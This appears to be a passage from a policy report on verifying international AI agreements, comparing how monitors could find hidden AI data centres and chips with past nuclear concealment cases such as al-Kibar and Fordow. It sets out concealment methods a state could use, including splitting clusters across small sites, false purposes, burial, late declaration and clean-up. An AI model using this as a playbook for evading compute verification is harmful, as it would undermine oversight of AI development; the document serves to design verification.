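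The match in Omaha is much closer than Epoch expects in general. Cooling equipment can run at different settings, so the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. In practice, the model's results have been between 77 and 118 per cent of other reference values, though this somewhat overstates its accuracy because Epoch used those values to tune it. Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time.

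Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The Federation of American Scientists compared several kinds of evidence at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch's cooling method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The substations gave a closer estimate. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one, and another was about the same size, so it probably supplied 150 as well, which the utility later confirmed. A state hiding a data centre would not publish its substations' capacity, so the wider range is a better guide to what monitors could expect.

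The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to the first working building in June 2025. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so turning fans leave coloured marks in an image. Epoch took these marks as a sign that the building was running. By August 2026, Epoch estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. But Huawei was not hiding the site, and Epoch also used company disclosures and a local government announcement.

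### How much power the chips need

An H100 chip by itself uses about 700 watts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 of them, together with the servers and other equipment around them, use about 130 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 megawatts for the same setup.

Newer chips do more work per watt. In late November 2026, the five largest sites listed by Epoch AI had between 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the IT power, and average power draw is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. The table applies these ratios to smaller sites and compares those sites with a centrifuge plant that could make about one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

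| H100-equivalents | Power capacity | Average draw | Compared with a 0.2 MW centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 2 MW | 0.6 to 1.6 MW | 3 to 8 times |
| 10,000 | 10 to 20 MW | 6 to 16 MW | 30 to 80 times |
| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | 60 to 160 MW | 300 to 800 times |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore give off two to six times as much heat as the reactor at al-Kibar. A site with only about 200 H100-equivalents would use roughly as much electricity as the centrifuge plant. Less efficient chips use more power and give off more heat for the same computing capacity. Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, around twice the figure for the American sites.

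These numbers are also falling. According to Scher and Thiergart, each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continues, 100,000 H100-equivalents will need about as much power in five years as 10,000 need now. But reactors will still give off as much heat in making the plutonium for one bomb as they do now.

### What searchers could expect to find at each size

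Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a site can be before the proposed detection methods fail. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common kind of AI chip.) They assumed about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, at the low end of the range in the table above.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Other users with a similar steady load |
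|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | Hundreds of data centres, smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Thousands of data centres, large hospitals, cold stores |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

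A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The towers would not be conclusive evidence, because there are so many small buildings, and 3 per cent of a million is still 30,000. However, many of those have only a small unit on the roof, while 10 megawatts of heat would need tall towers on the ground.

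A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the same kind of chillers as a hotel, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures still show only the outside, and the aircraft and drones need access to the country's airspace.

Electricity records could help because a data centre uses power at a steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories also have steady loads, and the utility has to be willing to share its records. Intercepting a site's outside connections might reveal little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site. Vibration sensors could pick up pumps and fans, even underground, but somebody would have to place them near a site already under suspicion. Whistleblowers and sales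 records are useful for sites of any size, though a small site has fewer employees and suppliers who might talk.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They took the threshold largely from a data centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis.

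The classifier also had an easier task than monitors would have, because it only had to recognise a data centre in a picture, while monitors would have to find one somewhere in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even very large ones. Epoch usually begins with an announcement or a news report. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. American analysts found al-Kibar in a similar way.

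By 3 December 2026 Epoch had mapped an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15 per cent in November 2025. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. An intelligence agency could search more thoroughly, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites. Still, it seems optimistic to expect monitors to find every site above 10 megawatts.

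Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state actively hiding its sites could conceal clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but say they have not studied concealment in depth.

Whether that is good enough depends on the limit monitors have to enforce. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations. At Epoch's rating of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, and assuming training achieves 40 per cent of this, 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. They would need 40 years to reach 10²⁷, while 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about five months. Monitors could probably enforce the loosest limit by looking for large sites, but they could not enforce the strictest one that way.

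### How many chips could be missing

Chip production records offer another check, because a hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than manufacturers have made. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these too, leaving "on the order of a million" as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

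The figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The subtraction is correct, but it supports a limit of 4.5 million, and reducing that to about a million is a judgement.

The figure of 4.5 million could be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers, and the top of most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. If Epoch had underestimated the world total by 10 per cent and traced the same number to owners, the untraced number would rise to 6.5 million. The ownership data also stop at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled that year. If it tripled again in 2026 and the untraced share stayed the same, about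 13.5 million would be unaccounted for.

The limit also assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden, but the owner can be known when the location is not. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had located sites with only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips. A government that could order its own companies to hand over chips would not need any untraced ones. It might also have more chips than the records suggest, since Epoch's figure for China leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 into the country in 2024.

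A limit of a million hidden H100-equivalents would not constrain a single cluster much. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1.5 million, so a hidden cluster of a million would be two-thirds its size. It would need 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts of capacity, and its power supply and cooling would probably expose it. The records matter more for chips spread over many places, because a million could fill 1,000 sites of 1,000, each with as much cooling equipment as a hotel.

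Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about chips not yet made. Very few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would then only have to find the chips already in circulation when the agreement began.

### What the images leave out

Imagery does not always show whether a data centre does AI work. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. At Horinger, Epoch judged that two of the three zones were for AI because they had more cooling than the third. This inference was reasonable, but a cryptocurrency mine can also use hundreds of megawatts.

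Identifying who uses a site is even harder. Epoch names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Many AI companies rent their computing, sometimes in another country. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Satellite images of such a site would not show that the customer was Chinese.

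The same chips can train a new model, answer the public's questions or choose which advertisements people see. Google and Meta use AI computing for all three, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An operator could switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one without changing anything outside the building. Interior photographs identified the reactor at al-Kibar, but photographs taken inside a data centre would show the same racks of computers whatever the computers were doing. Inspectors would therefore have to check the computations, for example by rerunning part of the work the operator had declared.

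## Which concealment methods would carry over to AI computing

States hid nuclear work in seven main ways. Few of these would hide an AI site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which needs 100 to 200 megawatts, but several would work for a site one-hundredth that size.

| Method | Where states used it | Would it work for a large AI site? |
|---|---|---|
| Working between satellite passes | Pokhran | No, except for short events |
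| Disguising the outline | Al-Kibar | Partly |
| Giving it a false purpose | Tarmiya | Yes, until inspectors get inside |
| Burying it | Fordow | Partly |
| Hiding power and cooling | Tarmiya, al-Kibar | No |
| Declaring it late | Natanz, Fordow | Yes, if the rules allow it |
| Clearing it after exposure | Al-Kibar, Lavizan-Shian | Partly |

### Hiding the site

India's crews worked at night and put their bulldozers back by dawn, but builders cannot remove a partly built data centre before each satellite pass. Construction usually takes 18 to 30 months, and training a large model can take months more. Monitors taking one photograph a day would have more than 500 after the first 18 months, minus those lost to cloud. Working between passes would hide only short events, such as a delivery of chips.

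Analysts can also find large projects that nobody has announced. In 2021 independent researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Silos are easier to recognise than data centres, though, because they repeat the same layout across open desert.

Syria's false roof and walls hid the shape of a reactor hall. A data hall is already a plain box, so analysts recognise it mainly by the equipment around it. Some of that equipment may be indoors for ordinary reasons, as water-cooled chillers usually are, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Monitors therefore cannot treat a lack of outdoor equipment as proof that a building is not a data centre. But a building that uses 100 megawatts must still release its heat outside. A smaller site in an existing building may have no clear signature, in which case its owner would not need to disguise it.

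Claiming a false purpose for a site would carry over best. A state could describe an AI site as ordinary computing or heavy industry, and monitors outside the site often could not disprove this. At Tarmiya and al-Kibar, evidence from inside the buildings settled the dispute over their purpose. An inspector in a data hall would recognise racks of AI chips, but might still not know whether the work on them was allowed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

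A military purpose would also give a state an excuse to keep inspectors out, as it did for Syria. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities for this reason.

Burying a data centre would hide its halls but not the power and cooling they need from outside. If Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges resembled the Pakistani design, they would take up about 1,500 square metres and use 0.6 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2,000 square metres but 10 to 20 megawatts, so it would have to get rid of 17 to 33 times as much heat from a space of similar size. Monitors could also look for the digging, the discarded rock and the power connection. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that an underground or disguised site would probably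 cost more and involve more accomplices, any of whom might talk. Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres comparatively unlikely, and think monitors could best detect them during construction and maintenance.

Hiding power and cooling does not work for large data centres. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have an average IT capacity of about 160 megawatts, some 800 times what a small centrifuge plant uses and more than six times the heat output of the reactor at al-Kibar. Syria piped the reactor's heat to the Euphrates, and the pipes became one of the best clues to what the building was. Iraq buried a power cable, but the substation remained visible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the massive chillers are hard to hide and are a key reason researchers can find large data centres at all. A large cluster also runs day and night, so thermal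 satellites would have many chances to detect it.

### Late declaration and clean-up

Declaring a site late could do more damage under an AI agreement than it did in Iran, because the forbidden work may take so little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The draft agreement rates an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training ran at 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in about seven hours. They would need almost ten months to reach a looser limit of 10²⁷, or about five months at Epoch's rating for the H100, which is twice as high.

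Iran reported Fordow more than a year before it planned to start the plant. That was late under the modified rule, but inspectors still visited before the centrifuges arrived. A state that declared a large AI site a week after switching it on could already have broken the stricter limit. Daley argues that finding a forbidden training run after somebody has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

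A clean-up would be easier in some ways than at a nuclear site. Chips leave no particles on the walls, and crews can reinstall them elsewhere and erase the computers' records. Syria and Iran kept fuel, equipment and documents that later incriminated them, because they did not want to lose what they had made. A trained model is a set of files, so a state could clear out the building and still keep the model on a few storage drives.

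A large stock of AI chips would be bulky to move. A standard server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, without the racks and cables. Moving them would take at least 80 heavy lorries, many more than were in the convoy that inspectors photographed at Falluja in 1991. The substations and cooling equipment would take longer to remove. An empty hall with 150 megawatts of cooling would be suspicious, but it would not prove what the chips had been used for.

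### How chips differ from uranium

Sixteen years after Syria landscaped a site linked to al-Kibar, inspectors could still find uranium there. Nothing comparable exists for computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out AI counterparts to the IAEA's methods, including checks on cloud customers, tracking of components, chips that report on their own use, audits, and monitoring by satellite and energy use. None of them does what environmental sampling does. (The same paper credits the IAEA's system with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants, but an opposition group exposed Natanz and Western intelligence identified Fordow.)

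Baker also argues that AI chips are harder to account for than uranium and plutonium, which are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. A chip gives off nothing distinctive, and a hidden one looks much like other computer hardware.

A state that wants a secret AI site has to get its chips from very few makers. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Iraq could build calutron parts in its own workshops, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would now be too large and complex for anyone to build in secret.

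Hidden chips also age, unlike uranium-235, which will be just as useful in a bomb in a hundred years. In five years, at the current rate of improvement, chips hidden today will be about a tenth as efficient as new ones. But they could still run everything they could before, and better algorithms would let them do more.

AI computing also differs in how many people know something about a project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for three well-known AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. Inspectors could interview such people, and a whistleblower programme could offer them money and protection.

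But hardly any of the 20,000 people in Iraq's programme talked. A government as ruthless as Saddam Hussein's, or one that tells each worker as little as Syria did, could keep hundreds of people quiet for a while. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems may take over much of the engineering. That would leave fewer people to interview, although some would still have to build and repair the site.

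### Finding sites or tracking chips

Monitors could look for secret data centres or track each chip from the factory to its destination. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, for three reasons.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could reliably find the sites that matter. Developers can divide a training run among several data centres, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model, and research on training over slower connections is making this easier. In their example, a state spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide such a site, and that it would accept the extra cost, which they put at 30 per cent for illustration.

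They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate than data centres are. They cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would find no AI chips in most of them, and some of the buildings would hold secret government networks. Finally, few factories would need watching, because fewer than 20 make advanced AI chips.

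Others are more confident about finding large sites. Daley describes a large training run as a reasonably visible industrial event that needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment. Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites with whistleblower reports, interviews and national intelligence.

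The two positions differ mainly on how far monitors can rely on searching for buildings. Baker and colleagues treat images, inspections and suppliers' records only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They expect more from people who know about the site and from tracking chips through the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should watch both construction and chips.

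Which concealment methods would carry over depends on the size of site that matters. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of high-end chips used over several months, and say that the practical limit could be hundreds of thousands. A search for power and cooling should work well at the higher figure unless a state divides the chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip sites are below the size at which satellite searches have been reliable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, a limit that satellites could not enforce.

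As algorithms become more efficient, developers can use smaller sites, which are easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Monitors might find a site with 100,000 by its cooling towers, but a site with 1,200 could use the same chillers as a hotel.

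Whether that defeats the search depends on what the governments want. If they want to stop anyone from ever reaching a certain level of AI ability, they have to look for ever smaller sites. Large sites remain important if governments only want to stop a rival from secretly getting ahead, because better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research to slow the gains, but research is even harder to see by satellite than a small data centre.

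Splitting a cluster across several sites does not make it safe from discovery. If monitors had a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 20 hidden sites, independently of the others, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a 1 per cent chance for each site, that would fall to 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and real discoveries are not independent, because the same supplier or engineer may know about several sites.

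The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit whose staff drafted the agreement, examines this problem in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The draft proposed limiting computing capacity to 16 H100-equivalents but did not limit memory, and MIRI found that this left a loophole for training spread over many small sites. MIRI added a memory limit, which in its simulations nearly doubled the cost of cheating and meant that cheating required five times as many sites.

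A state would then need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI thinks such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret, given whistleblowers, inspections and a thorough count of chips at the start. Its view is plausible because so many people would be involved. But the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and faster progress in distributed training would reduce the number of sites needed.

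Smuggling is also the clearest weakness of chip tracking. According to Epoch AI, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, some of them bound for China. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, enough for 16 of Scher and Thiergart's sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that developers can rent data centres in other countries, so knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it.

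These diversions happened under export controls, which do not put an inspector in every chip factory. An agreement could, and Koopmanschap and Barten think factory inspection would work even if the limit fell to a very small number of chips. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit falls. If tracking worked, monitors would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. Tracking therefore seems the better foundation, and the search for sites matters most in the first few years, while hidden chips are still competitive. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips monitors would have to find.

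### What an AI agreement could borrow

An AI agreement could copy Modified Code 3.1 and require states to declare a large data centre when they decide to build it, so that starting construction without declaring it would be a breach. The rule would also have to cover existing data centres, because a state could install AI chips in those. Governments should put the rule in the agreement itself, since Iran could argue that it was free to drop the modified code partly because the code was in a subsidiary document of uncertain legal force.

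Declaring the building is not enough, because a state can do forbidden work at a permitted site. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would also have to declare any training run above a certain size before it starts.

The IAEA's design checks would transfer easily. Its inspectors visit a plant during construction to check that it matches the declared plans. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, to check that there are no hidden rooms for extra chips. Inspectors could also compare the power and cooling with the declared number of chips. If a site had cooling for 100 megawatts but its declared chips needed only 40, the operator would have to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, because companies often build before all their chips arrive. Such checks need early information, which the IAEA did not have at Fordow.

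The most important lesson from Iraq is that inspectors need access to undeclared sites. Inspectors there never asked to see the buildings that held the calutrons. Baker finds that the Additional Protocol made it politically much easier to ask for such visits. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections, which a government can demand at a site it suspects.

For AI, these visits would have to happen much faster. The IAEA waited almost two months to see al-Kibar after it asked, and more than three years to take samples at Parchin. Uranium particles can survive such delays, but a state could empty a small computing site in a day. The two hours' notice in Saudi Arabia's 2026 safeguards text would be a better model if it also applied to undeclared places.

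States could decline such inspections, as they can decline the Additional Protocol, but chips also offer a way to put pressure on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries without internationally certified AI regulation should be barred from importing advanced chips. Access to chips could likewise depend on accepting inspections, though this would put little pressure on a country that makes its own, as China increasingly does.

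Inspectors could start by counting chips, sealing doors and installing cameras, which would resemble what the IAEA already does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Checking what the chips compute is much harder. The paper cites an auditing scheme by Brundage and colleagues whose strictest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. They considered that level not yet feasible.

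Inspections also reveal secrets, and Daley expects this to be a serious obstacle. Records of chip use could show how fast a rival can expand its computing, or which sites do national security work. If a government restricts the records to protect these secrets, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access. Baker is more hopeful, because states accepted similar risks in nuclear agreements. Nearly all of them disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based some of their nuclear weapons.

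Baker also found that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. He recommends starting AI inspections with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. The IAEA's expansion took decades and followed a major failure in Iraq. Daley thinks governments cannot wait that long with AI and should test monitoring methods together before they negotiate.

Even with good tests, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements, not technical findings. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.
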